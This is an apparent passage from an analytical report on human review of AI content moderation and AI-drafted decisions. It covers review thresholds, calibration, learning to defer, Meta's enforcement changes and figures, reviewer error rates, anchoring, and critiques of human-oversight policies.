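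Even the mildest of these distortions would make the cost rule miss posts that a person should review. Suppose the invented platform applies the limits 0.13 and 0.71 to raw scores that need a temperature of 2.7. A raw score of 0.13 then corresponds to a true probability of 0.33, and a raw score of 0.71 to 0.58. Posts with a true probability between 0.13 and 0.33 stay up, and software removes those between 0.58 and 0.71, although a person should review both groups. To review the right posts, the platform would have to set its limits at raw scores of about 0.006 and 0.92.

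Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so a platform that chooses its thresholds by measuring precision and recall directly, as in the table of 10 million posts, doesn't need it. It also can't fix a model that ranks posts badly. When Hu set aside the half of the items on which each model was least confident, as if for human review, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B. For OLMo it was still 24.7%, although OLMo had the lowest calibration error of the models in Hu's main ranking. Reviewing half of all posts would also be impossible on a large platform. In the invented example, it would mean reviewing five million posts a day.

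The right correction can depend on the task. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, compared several methods on guard models, which are LLMs trained specifically to detect unsafe text. Temperature scaling worked better for judging chatbot responses. For user prompts, most models did better with contextual calibration, which estimates a model's bias from its output on an almost empty input and corrects for it.

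A more serious problem is that calibration depends on prevalence. Half of Hu's items were harmful, but only one in 200 posts on the invented platform is. If a score of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated on the balanced test, the odds of a violation there are nine to one. On the platform, the odds fall by a factor of 199 if its harmful and harmless posts otherwise resemble those in the test, so the true probability is about 4%. Under the cost rule, a post with that score isn't worth reviewing, although the test result suggested removing it automatically. The platform needs to calibrate on a random sample of its own posts and recalibrate when its traffic changes.

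Prevalence also affects which model is best. Hu calculates that OLMo has the lowest total error of the general-purpose models when at most 5% of items are harmful and both kinds of error are weighted equally. It misses 54% of harmful items, but its total is lowest because it wrongly flags fewer harmless ones than the others do. Its false-positive rate is still 9.8%, compared with 1% at the invented platform's low threshold. The benchmarks contain many deliberately difficult items, so the rate on ordinary posts may be lower.

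Even the order of the answers can change whether a model flags too much or too little. Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" for four models on three of the benchmarks. In four of the 12 combinations, a model that had tended to flag too much now flagged too little, or the reverse. A platform that edits its prompt may therefore need to remeasure its error rates before relying on its old thresholds.

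### When reviewers run out of hours

The cost rule assumes that the platform can buy as many reviews as it wants at the same price. If it has only 1,000 reviewer hours a day, enough for 60,000 posts, it should use them on the posts where a review saves the most. At the costs above, those are the posts with a probability near 1/3.

A shortage of reviewers in effect raises the price of a review. With a human error rate of 5%, doubling the price from 1 to 2 narrows the band of posts worth reviewing from 0.13–0.71 to 0.23–0.52. At a price of 3, no post is worth reviewing. The band shrinks from both ends, so a shortage increases both kinds of error. Posts that drop out at the bottom stay up, including some violations, and software removes those that drop out at the top, including some harmless ones.

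Fixed thresholds also work poorly when the workload varies. A band that suits a quiet day will overload reviewers on election night and may leave them idle at other times. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) proposes a rule that accounts for the queue. The system estimates the expected harm of the better automatic decision, as the cost rule does, and multiplies it by how long people will keep viewing the post. It then compares the result with the number of similar posts already waiting. The longer the queue, the higher that result must be for a new post to be sent to review.

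In their mathematical model, Lykouris and Weng measure each policy's excess loss, meaning its loss beyond that of an ideal policy with the same limits on reviewers. If posts stay in view 100 times longer, the excess loss grows at least 100-fold for a platform that relies only on AI or only on people. Under their rule, the guaranteed upper limit on excess loss grows only tenfold. They assume that reviewers always recognise the true harm of a post, so the results don't cover reviewers who make mistakes under pressure.

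The same work gives a reason to doubt that people should always review the borderline posts. Every post of one type might do 1 unit of harm. Of a second type, nine posts in ten might do 10 units of good and one might do 40 units of harm, for an average of 5 units of good per post. The first type is closer on average to the line between harm and good, but reviewing it is pointless because every such post should come down. Reviewing the second type finds the harmful posts, and removing them prevents an average of 4 units of harm per post reviewed.

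Reviewers' decisions also become the data that train the classifier, so if people see only posts in the band, the classifier learns little about the rest. Lykouris and Weng would therefore reserve some review time for posts whose labels would improve later decisions, even when those posts hardly need review themselves.

Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which people review tweets in order of predicted hatefulness and early engagement, meaning the likes, replies and reposts a tweet gets in its first ten minutes. With the number of moderators that X (formerly Twitter) reported in 2023, the simulated system prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. About 1,000 moderators were enough for a large reduction in German, but a similar reduction in Arabic required at least ten times as many.

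Preventing 80% of the engagement would have cost an estimated 1.3% of the company's annual revenue for English, about $21 million a year for German, and 7.9% of revenue for all eight languages. Tonneau and colleagues call this feasible because it is less than the maximum fines under British and German law, although their comparison for all eight languages was not statistically significant. A company has little reason to treat the maximum fine as its budget if regulators seldom impose one. The estimates still show that much of the hate stayed up because nobody was available to read posts that the classifiers had already ranked highly.

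### Learning to defer

It is better to choose cases for human review by whether a person would be more likely than the software to be right, not just by how likely the software is to be wrong. Madras and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2018, called learning to defer, and Mozannar and Sontag developed it further in 2020. The method uses past decisions to find the cases in which people outperform the software.

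Its objective adds up the losses from both decision-makers, as *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of such systems, sets out. For each post x, let r(x) be 1 if the system sends the post to a person and 0 if it decides alone. The loss for that post is:

(1 − r(x)) × machine's loss + r(x) × human's loss

During training, the engineers look for the classifier and deferral rule that minimize the total. They can train the classifier first and then the deferral rule, or train both together. Joint training can fit the classifier to the posts it will decide without human review, since its mistakes on posts sent to reviewers won't count.

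An invented example shows how learning to defer differs from a review band. A platform receives 100 ambiguous insults and 100 threats in local slang, and its reviewers have time for only one group. The software has low confidence on the insults and gets 30 wrong. Reviewers get 28 of them wrong because the rule itself is vague. The software has higher confidence on the threats and gets 10 wrong, but reviewers who know the slang get 2 wrong. A review band, which routes cases by confidence, sends reviewers the insults and prevents 2 errors, while learning to defer sends them the threats and prevents 8.

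Some evidence suggests that the posts that are hard for software to classify are also hard for people. Tonneau and colleagues found that their annotators agreed only moderately at the boundary between hate and other speech, and most on the extreme cases. If platform reviewers are similar, sending them posts from the middle of the scale gives them many of the posts they judge least reliably. *AI, Meet Human* suggests satire as a better use of their time, since people can often recognise implied meaning that a classifier misses.

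The drawback is that the system can learn where people do better only if it has reviewers' verdicts on a wide range of posts and reliable answers to compare them with. Those answers have to come from more careful reviewers or from experts. If the workforce changes, or the platform moves a queue from Lisbon to Manila, the old comparison may no longer hold.

Recent tests in moderation cover only part of learning to defer. Bachar and colleagues' second model treats every human reviewer as correct, and its results on short videos were uneven. For GPT-4o mini, it cut the reported cost from $37 under the best simple rule to $22, but for the open models Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.2 11B it brought no improvement, even by the paper's generous formula. Hu's tests also do not show whether a reviewer would have corrected the items that were difficult for a model. Until researchers measure human and machine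 errors on the same random sample of posts, the advantage of learning to defer on a real platform remains largely a prediction.

### Meta's higher thresholds

Meta changed its thresholds in January 2025. In December 2024 it was removing millions of items a day, and it estimated that one to two in every ten of these removals may have been mistakes, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). That implies a precision of 80% to 90%, excluding actions against large spam attacks.

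Meta switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, added signals to others, and raised the confidence threshold for automated removal. In some cases it required several layers of review before removing a post. For less serious violations, it relied more on users' reports. In the same period, it began using LLMs to clear posts from review queues when they were highly confident that a post broke no rule, which leaves reviewers more time for the rest.

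Suppose the invented platform raises its high threshold, which lowers recall from 70% to 60% and the false-positive rate from 0.02% to 0.005%. Precision rises from 95% to 98%, and about 6,500 more posts a day enter the review band, adding 108 hours of work a day. If the platform doesn't hire more reviewers and leaves those posts up, each day it removes about 1,500 fewer harmless posts but misses 5,000 more violations. That exchange is worthwhile only if the platform considers a wrongful removal more than three times as bad as a missed violation.

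Meta's later reports allow a rough comparison with what happened. The table shows wrongful removals beside the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook, the category in which Meta most clearly linked an increase to its changes. Meta measures prevalence as a share of content views, so a widely seen post counts for more than one that few people saw.

| Period | Wrongful removals | Violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change in violent content |
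|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 10–20% of removals | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| First quarter of 2025 | Half as many in the US | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Down more than 75% in the US since the effort began | Higher, no figure in the summary | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Under 10% of removals on Facebook, under 13% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and workflows, which affected labelling |
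| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Steady, apart from a brief bug | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
| Second quarter of 2026 | About 9% on Facebook, 8% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Mistakes in the United States fell sharply, but the drop is hard to interpret because Meta's reports don't make clear whether it counted mistakes or measured them as a share of removals. If it counted them, removing less would by itself have lowered the number, as Social Media Today pointed out. Meta did remove much less, taking down 3.4 million items for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, compared with 7.4 million a year earlier, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Removals for bullying and harassment fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million.

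Precision is a better test, because removing fewer posts doesn't improve it by itself. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures, more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. By mid-2026 they were about 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Compared with the estimate of 80% to 90% for December 2024, Facebook's figure could be an improvement of anywhere from one to eleven percentage points. The earlier estimate was rough, and Meta may have calculated it differently.

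Even the improved rate leaves many mistakes. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports that Meta's figures for the third quarter of 2025 included more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. The Facebook removals average about 400,000 a day.

Violent content roughly tripled as a share of views between late 2024 and mid-2026. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed the rise in that quarter to changes the company had made to reduce mistakes, and said it had since taken steps to limit the effect. But the biggest jump in the table came with a change in how reviewers labelled the samples, and the latest jump may reflect wars and other events. Nobody outside Meta can use the published figures to separate these causes.

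For most other kinds of violation, Meta reported little change in prevalence. Bullying on Facebook rose slightly in early 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. According to the bullying page of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, this measure includes only bullying that a reviewer can recognise without a deeper understanding of the context. It therefore leaves out a cruel joke that only the victim's classmates would understand, which software is also likely to miss.

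The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, reached a much more negative conclusion after examining nearly eight million Facebook comments directed at 100 members of the US Congress in the six months before and after the change. Threats of violence rose from 1,800 to 7,600 and hateful comments from 6,900 to more than 30,000, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the total number of abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000.

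These figures are counts, and the number of comments in the sample also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million. As a share of all comments, threats and hate each increased by about 70% and abuse as a whole by about 28%, while bullying did not increase. A politician who receives four times as many threats is still worse off, even though the share of threats rose by less. But Meta had also begun to recommend more political content, so the counts don't isolate the effect of its thresholds.

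The CCDH used two of OpenAI's LLMs to identify the abuse and reported an accuracy of about 79% after manual checks. If the models had classified only 79% of all comments correctly, their errors would far outnumber the abusive comments, so the figure presumably describes the comments they flagged. Meta questioned the conclusions and said its own data showed a stable prevalence of hate speech throughout 2025. Both findings could be correct, since a surge of abuse on 100 politicians' pages would barely change an average over everything people view on Facebook.

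The CCDH also examined whether users' reports made up for the reduced automation. Automatic removals fell from 35 million to 17.2 million between the two half-years, while reports from users rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million. Some of the removals that no longer happened would have been mistakes, but most would have been correct at the precision Meta estimated for late 2024.

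## How well reviewers catch AI mistakes

A reviewer can correct an AI system's mistake, but can also change an output that was right. Suppose the system errs at rate e, and the reviewer catches a share d of its errors and wrongly changes a share f of its correct outputs. The share of wrong results after review is:

e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × f

The first term is the share of decisions where the reviewer missed an error, and the second is the share where the reviewer added one. With d = 60% and f = 1%, review cuts an error rate of 5% to 2.95%, but it raises an error rate of 1% to 1.39%. The break-even point is e = f / (d + f), here about 1.6%. If the system's error rate is lower than that, review adds more errors than it removes.

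If reviewers with these values of d and f checked every automated removal at TikTok, the share of wrong results would fall only from 2.4%, according to the company's figures, to about 1.9%. The reviewers would restore two videos that broke a rule for every three harmless ones.

The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, unlike the rule for choosing which posts to review. In 10,000 account closures with an AI error rate of 1%, the reviewer would reopen 60 wrongly closed accounts and 99 that should have stayed closed. The review is still worthwhile if wrongly closing an account does more than 1.65 times as much harm as wrongly reopening one.

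*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of reviewer error. The study asked 2,784 US crowdworkers to check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules to recognise. If f is 1%, the break-even error rate is 1.2% for the errors that were easiest to catch and 3.1% for the hardest. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction, and only 21% of participants handled it correctly.

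Participants who were sceptical of AI were more accurate overall. They caught more errors but also changed more correct figures. However, four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the results were wrong, which favours distrust. If a system errs once in a hundred cases, the same distrust could reduce accuracy.

### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments to test whether a person and an AI system together do better than either alone, as supporters of human review often assume. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

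Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI. The table gives the differences in Hedges' g, which measures them in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Combination compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of people or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

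AI helped people in both analyses, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. In the 2024 analysis, the combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than AI, but adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 when AI was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, AI alone was 73% accurate, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. In a similar experiment on identifying birds, AI was also 73% accurate, but people reached 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine.

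Human reviewers are most likely to reduce accuracy on tasks that AI does better than people, which are also the tasks companies have most reason to automate.

The result also depended on the kind of task. Choosing between fixed options, as a moderator does, produced a loss of 0.27, while open-ended creation produced a gain of 0.19 that was not statistically significant. Writing an award is closer to open-ended creation, but approving or rejecting a finished draft is closer to choosing between fixed options.

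The better of people alone and AI alone is a demanding standard, because an organisation has to know in advance which is better. If a contract or a law requires a person to decide, comparing with people alone is more useful, and by that comparison AI has a clear benefit on average.

The 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. It also linked AI explanations to larger gains over people working alone, whereas the 2024 analysis found no significant effect of explanations. These are associations between studies that differed in many other ways. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the human authors checked only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes allowed a comparison with AI alone.

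*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) splits 122 questions on which confidence was low by whether the AI model answered them correctly. Help based on the model's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right. Where it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. The paper attributes the gap to over-reliance, but the evidence is indirect because people did no worse with the help. The gap did not appear when people answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers.

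Expertise doesn't guarantee better use of AI. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), 95 people judged whether tutors had praised students appropriately, with help from versions of GPT-4 that were up to 88% accurate. People with AI did better than people alone but worse than AI alone. Experienced tutors often overrode correct advice, while people without tutoring experience followed it more consistently and gained more from it.

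### Tests on moderators, judges and lawyers

Few published experiments use professional moderators. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) tested how explanations affect their speed. Generic explanations made no difference, and moderators often ignored them. Structured explanations made moderators faster, but this doesn't show that they caught more mistakes.

An LLM's explanations can also mislead reviewers. *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (2023) warns that they could convince a moderator that a harmless post is hateful. In *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), people who saw an LLM's explanations agreed more with its labels, and so with one another. A platform that uses agreement between reviewers as a sign of quality could mistake the LLM's influence for accuracy.

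The evidence from courts mostly concerns risk scores, which estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a hearing. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. But in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a risk score had little effect on judges' decisions, according to preliminary findings cited in *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024). After Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing, its overall incarceration rate did not fall, partly because judges followed the score more for some groups than others.

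Generative AI has had a larger measured effect on court output. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 judges in Pakistan to three groups. The first received an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and training designed for it, the second received JudgeGPT and general training, and the control group received only the general training. The first group used the tool about four times as much as the second. A district with a typical share of judges from the first group resolved an estimated 6.3% more cases a year than it would have with none.

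Appeals fell slightly, and measures of writing quality did not worsen. These results are encouraging, but an appeal rate doesn't show how many errors judges caught, since a losing party may accept a wrong judgment to avoid the expense of an appeal. The judges also used the tool mainly for research and to improve their own drafts, so the trial is a better guide to AI assistance than to the review of AI-written decisions.

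Nielsen and colleagues gave 206 law students legal complaints to assess, with AI highlighting, a one-sentence AI summary, both or neither. Highlighting cut the time they needed by 30% without reducing the measured quality of their work. Summaries had no effect on time or quality, and the two together saved less time than highlighting alone. This may be because highlighting directs readers to the original text, while a summary gives them another text to check.

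Arbitrators didn't review a complete AI-written award in any of these experiments, so the results don't include values of d and f for that task. Reviewing a draft may be harder than checking a single figure or label, because the arbitrator also has to notice what the draft leaves out.

### Why reviewers miss errors

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) describes two forms of automation bias: following a system's wrong advice despite contrary evidence, and failing to act because the system gave no alert. For example, an arbitrator might accept a wrong date in a draft award, or overlook a defence that the draft never mentions. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of drug prescribing in which errors rose by 56.9% when software wrongly indicated that a drug was unsuitable.

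Anchoring is harder to spot than automation bias because a reviewer may reject the AI's answer and still end up too close to it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, looks for both effects in people's estimates from tissue images. It counts automation bias when a participant's own estimate was on the correct side of a 25% cut-off but the AI prediction and the participant's AI-assisted estimate were both on the wrong side. To capture smaller shifts, it measures how far the assisted estimate moved from the participant's own towards the AI's. By that measure, an arbitrator who would have awarded $200,000 but settles on $300,000 after seeing an AI draft for $400,000 has moved half the distance. A record of approvals and changes would show only that the arbitrator had corrected the draft.

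Legal training doesn't prevent anchoring. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes 2006 experiments by Englich and colleagues in which experienced legal professionals shifted their sentences towards random numbers, including numbers they had rolled themselves with dice. Thomson Reuters' *Invisible judgments* mentions a study of 167 US federal magistrate judges that also found anchoring. The figure in a draft award will probably influence an arbitrator at least as much as a dice roll, since the arbitrator has good reason to think it relevant.

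Agudo and colleagues' first experiment suggests that anchoring can make judgments less accurate even when few people accept the AI's assessment. They asked 150 lay people in Spain to judge three simulated criminal cases with help from a fictitious AI system, which gave the wrong assessment in the last case. Among participants who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen it. Yet when participants could confirm or change the wrong assessment, only 25 of the 150 kept it. By subtraction, 67 chose the middle option, "medium" probability of guilt, although the testimony clearly pointed to one side. Some of them would have been unsure even without the AI's assessment.

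Fatigue is a separate problem, because a tired reviewer can miss errors without trusting the machine. The evidence on fatigue is limited. Beck and colleagues' participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the rest, but they may have sped up because they had learned the task. A ten-table experiment also provides little evidence about the sixth hour of a moderator's shift. A platform could measure fatigue by randomly assigning similar cases to different hours and comparing how many errors reviewers catch.

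Time pressure can affect even a fresh reviewer. Earlier research that Beck and colleagues cite found stronger anchoring when people had less time to decide. This matters for a moderator with one minute per post and for an arbitrator whose fixed fee is based on a draft saving many hours.

Reviewers may also have a personal reason to agree with the AI. Albright's results are consistent with recommendations changing how much a judge risks by making certain decisions. A judge who follows a recommendation can point to it if the decision turns out badly. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, describe the related worry that officials will rely too much on algorithms because they fear punishment for departing from them. Better explanations would do little to reduce that fear, since the reviewer may already know the advice is wrong.

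### Does oversight legitimise bad systems?

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policy documents on the use of algorithms by governments, including 23 proposed or enacted laws. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, but an agency can comply by having someone approve each output without reading it. Others leave the final decision to a person, but people often override algorithms in the wrong cases. The strictest require "meaningful" oversight without defining it. They usually require reviewers to understand the system, be free to disagree and consider all the evidence, but Green finds little sign that these conditions improve decisions.

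He also argues that if the public believes a person will catch the mistakes, a government can introduce a system that it would otherwise have to fix or abandon. When a mistake then causes harm, the reviewer is blamed despite having had little power over the system's design, while the officials who chose it and the company that sold it escape responsibility. A moderator who has to approve hundreds of AI decisions a day could be in the same position.

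Green's main example is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion to guard against the score's errors. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that the score is pointless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, the court needed evidence that judges could tell its good advice from its bad.

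Newer experiments support the claim that oversight can reassure people without protecting them. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) call this danger "human-washing". In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, they asked 7,651 participants about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants considered decisions by an algorithm less fair than those by a person. The gap disappeared when a person reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even if the review was minimal. Among Black liberal participants, it only narrowed. The experiments measured perceived fairness, so they don't show whether the reviewed decisions were any better.

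The main reply to Green is that organisations can design review and test it. Much of his evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which a judge can't check at the time. An arbitrator, however, can check whether a contract contains the clause that a draft cites, and a moderator can watch the video. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's mistakes. Reviewers' performance also varies with the task, as the catch rates of 82% and 31% show, so better design could improve it.

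Green's proposal allows for this reply. He wants agencies to show that an algorithm and any human oversight of it work, and to get public approval, before using them. The remaining disagreement is largely about who bears the burden of proof, and on the present evidence Green is right that it should fall on the organisation using the system. A company that hasn't measured how many errors its reviewers catch, and how many they add, can't claim that review makes its decisions more accurate.

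### Designing the reviewer's task

The most direct protection against anchoring is to have reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. In an earlier experiment that Agudo and colleagues describe, people choosing healthier dishes did better with a faulty AI system if they had judged for themselves first. In Agudo and colleagues' own study, however, the share of these participants giving the right answer fell from 66.2% to 43.2% once they saw the AI's wrong assessment, which was not significantly better than the 34.2% among those who saw it from the start. The first judgment therefore needs to affect how the case is handled, for example by sending the case to another person whenever that judgment differs from the AI's answer.

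Reviewers who judge before seeing the AI's assessment also go without its help when it is right. In the two cases where the fictitious system was right, 63.2% of participants who had seen its assessments got both right, compared with 35.1% of those who had not yet seen them. A practical compromise for an arbitrator might be to read the parties' submissions and write down a provisional answer on each issue, including the sum, before opening the draft, although the draft would then save less time. On a platform, hiding the score isn't enough, because reviewers still know that software flagged the post for review.

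An organisation can measure d by planting known errors among ordinary cases, and f by including outputs it knows to be correct. Precise estimates need many cases. If a reviewer catches 60 of 100 planted errors and wrongly changes 10 of 1,000 correct outputs, the true d could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70% and f from 0.5% to 1.8%. The break-even error rate could then be as low as 0.7% or as high as 3.5%. A large platform can collect enough cases, but an arbitration provider with only a few AI-drafted awards can't. It would have to test arbitrators on drafts from closed or invented disputes, which also avoids the risk of issuing an award that contains a planted error.

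There is less reason to expect planted errors to keep reviewers alert. Beck and colleagues showed some participants three wrong suggestions at the start and others three correct ones, and the two groups handled the later suggestions in much the same way. But they did not tell participants about the errors, and a warning after each missed error might work better. Feedback doesn't always change behaviour, though. In *Machine assisted decision making*, lay people who learned the true outcome after each bail case became no more likely to follow the machine's advice.

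Checking sources one by one turns a vague instruction to review a draft into questions with definite answers, such as whether a cited case exists, whether it supports the sentence it follows, and whether the sum matches the invoices. The results on divided tasks in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* support this approach only indirectly. Mehmood and colleagues' targeted training similarly moved judges towards tasks such as improving a text and away from open legal questions, where answers are harder to verify. A checklist could have exposed the problem when a Quebec arbitrator did not check citations, but it can't reveal an argument missing from the draft.

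Accepting an output should take a reviewer as much effort as rejecting it. When Beck and colleagues required participants to supply the correct figure after rejecting a suggestion, they rejected fewer suggestions. They missed more errors but also made fewer mistaken changes, so accuracy hardly changed. A platform that requires a written reason only for overruling the software makes it easier to agree than to disagree. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove that imbalance.

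A minimum review time would stop a reviewer from approving a decision in two seconds, but there is little evidence that it would do more. In Beck and colleagues' study, the total time participants spent was almost unrelated to their accuracy. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, slower participants were more accurate and caught more errors, though they also changed more correct figures. But those participants chose to take longer, and a reviewer who has to wait for a timer may not use the time to think.

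The effect of double review depends on what happens when two reviewers disagree. The table is based on two hypothetical reviewers who each catch 60% of errors, wrongly change 1% of correct outputs and judge independently of each other.

| AI error rate | One reviewer | Two reviewers, either can change the output | Two reviewers, both must agree to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.95% | 2.69% | 3.21% |
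| 1% | 1.39% | 2.13% | 0.65% |

Letting either reviewer change the output works best for the less accurate system, but it more than doubles the errors for the more accurate one, where requiring both to agree reduces them. Two people who have seen the same AI explanation are unlikely to err independently, so a second reviewer will probably help less in practice than in the table. Hiding the AI's answer and the first reviewer's verdict from the second reviewer would help.

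Tracking how often each reviewer disagrees with the AI takes little effort, but the resulting rate is easy to misread. Agudo and colleagues report that officials in Catalonia disagreed with RisCanvi, a system that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, only 3.2% of the time. They consider this too little disagreement, since only 18% of prisoners rated high-risk went on to reoffend. But a prisoner can be high-risk without being more likely than not to reoffend, so those figures alone don't show how often officials should have disagreed.

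If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, a reviewer who catches 60% of its errors (d) and wrongly reverses 1% of its correct decisions (f) will disagree with it in about 4% of cases. Someone who reversed 4% of decisions at random would have the same disagreement rate but would raise the error rate to 8.6%. According to Green, some official guidance nevertheless treats very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. A target for disagreement would encourage reviewers to overrule correct decisions. The disagreement rate is more useful for spotting a reviewer who differs sharply from colleagues with similar cases. A supervisor can then check that reviewer's work against known answers.

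### Where people add information

Human reviewers are most useful when they have relevant information that the system lacks. In the invented Lisbon case, someone from the neighbourhood may know that the caption's friendly invitation to visit a man is how a local gang announces an attack. *HateBuffer* (2025) explains that judging hate speech often requires such background knowledge about the person or group it targets.

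Local knowledge also helps people recognise satire, though they sometimes mistake it for sincerity. Their advantage over the classifier on new slang is temporary, because the classifier can learn from their decisions. Platforms gain most from local knowledge if they send posts to moderators who have it, rather than to whoever is free.

A reviewer may also have evidence the model lacks. A bail judge can hear from a defence lawyer about a defendant's family and job, while a risk score may use only age and criminal history. A moderator might see that an account posted the same threat yesterday. This advantage is smaller in an arbitration decided only on documents, because the arbitrator and the AI system both have the parties' files. The arbitrator still has an advantage if the system has misread a scanned invoice, or if the arbitrator asks a party to clarify an ambiguous email.

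Vague standards require a different contribution from reviewers, because whether a delay was "reasonable", or a gruesome video is newsworthy enough to stay up, depends partly on values that the rule leaves to the decision-maker. Green thinks this discretion is necessary for treating people as individuals, but it also allows bias and inconsistency. *Man and machine* (2026) cites studies of asylum and immigration cases in which judges differed enormously even though courts had assigned the cases at random.

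When the standard is vague, d and f are undefined until somebody decides what counts as an error. A platform can ask several experienced reviewers to judge the same posts separately, and assume there is a right answer only for the posts they agree on. On the other posts, a reviewer who overrules the AI may be making a legitimate choice that another careful reviewer would not make.

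## Replacing reviewers with AI and auditing the result

In March 2026, Meta announced that AI systems would take over much of its reviewers' work over the next few years. When fewer people check decisions as part of daily moderation, a company loses much of its everyday evidence about mistakes and has to audit random samples to collect it instead.

### Meta's plan

Meta wants AI to do work it considers better suited to technology, including repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their tactics. According to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), Meta will also rely less on outside contractors, which have included Accenture. Meta's own experts will still write the rules, train and evaluate the systems, and make the most complex decisions.

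Meta promises that people will play a "key role" in appeals against account closures and in reports to the police, which could mean anything from approving each decision to supervising the software. On a companion page, Meta says more specifically that people will make the final decision on appeals against account closures.

Meta says it will move to "AI-first enforcement" only when the technology has consistently outperformed its existing systems in all its tests. That condition becomes easier to meet if the existing systems get worse, for example because experienced reviewers have left. Each model must also meet accuracy benchmarks, but Meta has not said what they are.

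The published results come from Meta's own early tests. AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, and its error rate was more than 60% lower. It found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. User reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by over 80%, and views of ads with scams and other serious violations fell by 7%.

These percentages are hard to interpret without the underlying counts. Suppose reviewers remove 100 posts for solicitation, 10 of them wrongly. If AI finds twice as many violating posts and cuts the share of removals that are wrongful by 60%, from 10% to 4%, it removes 180 violating posts and seven or eight harmless ones, so the number of wrongful removals falls by only a quarter. The doubling also doesn't show how many violations remain, since AI could have raised the share of violations caught from 10% to 20% or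 from 45% to 90%.

### What has happened since March

By June, LLMs had replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta planned to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. If LLMs were already handling about half of the requests for those types in June, the increase would cut the requests that still reached a person by at least four-fifths. The requests that LLMs took over first may have been the easier ones, so the share doesn't show how much of the difficult work people still do.

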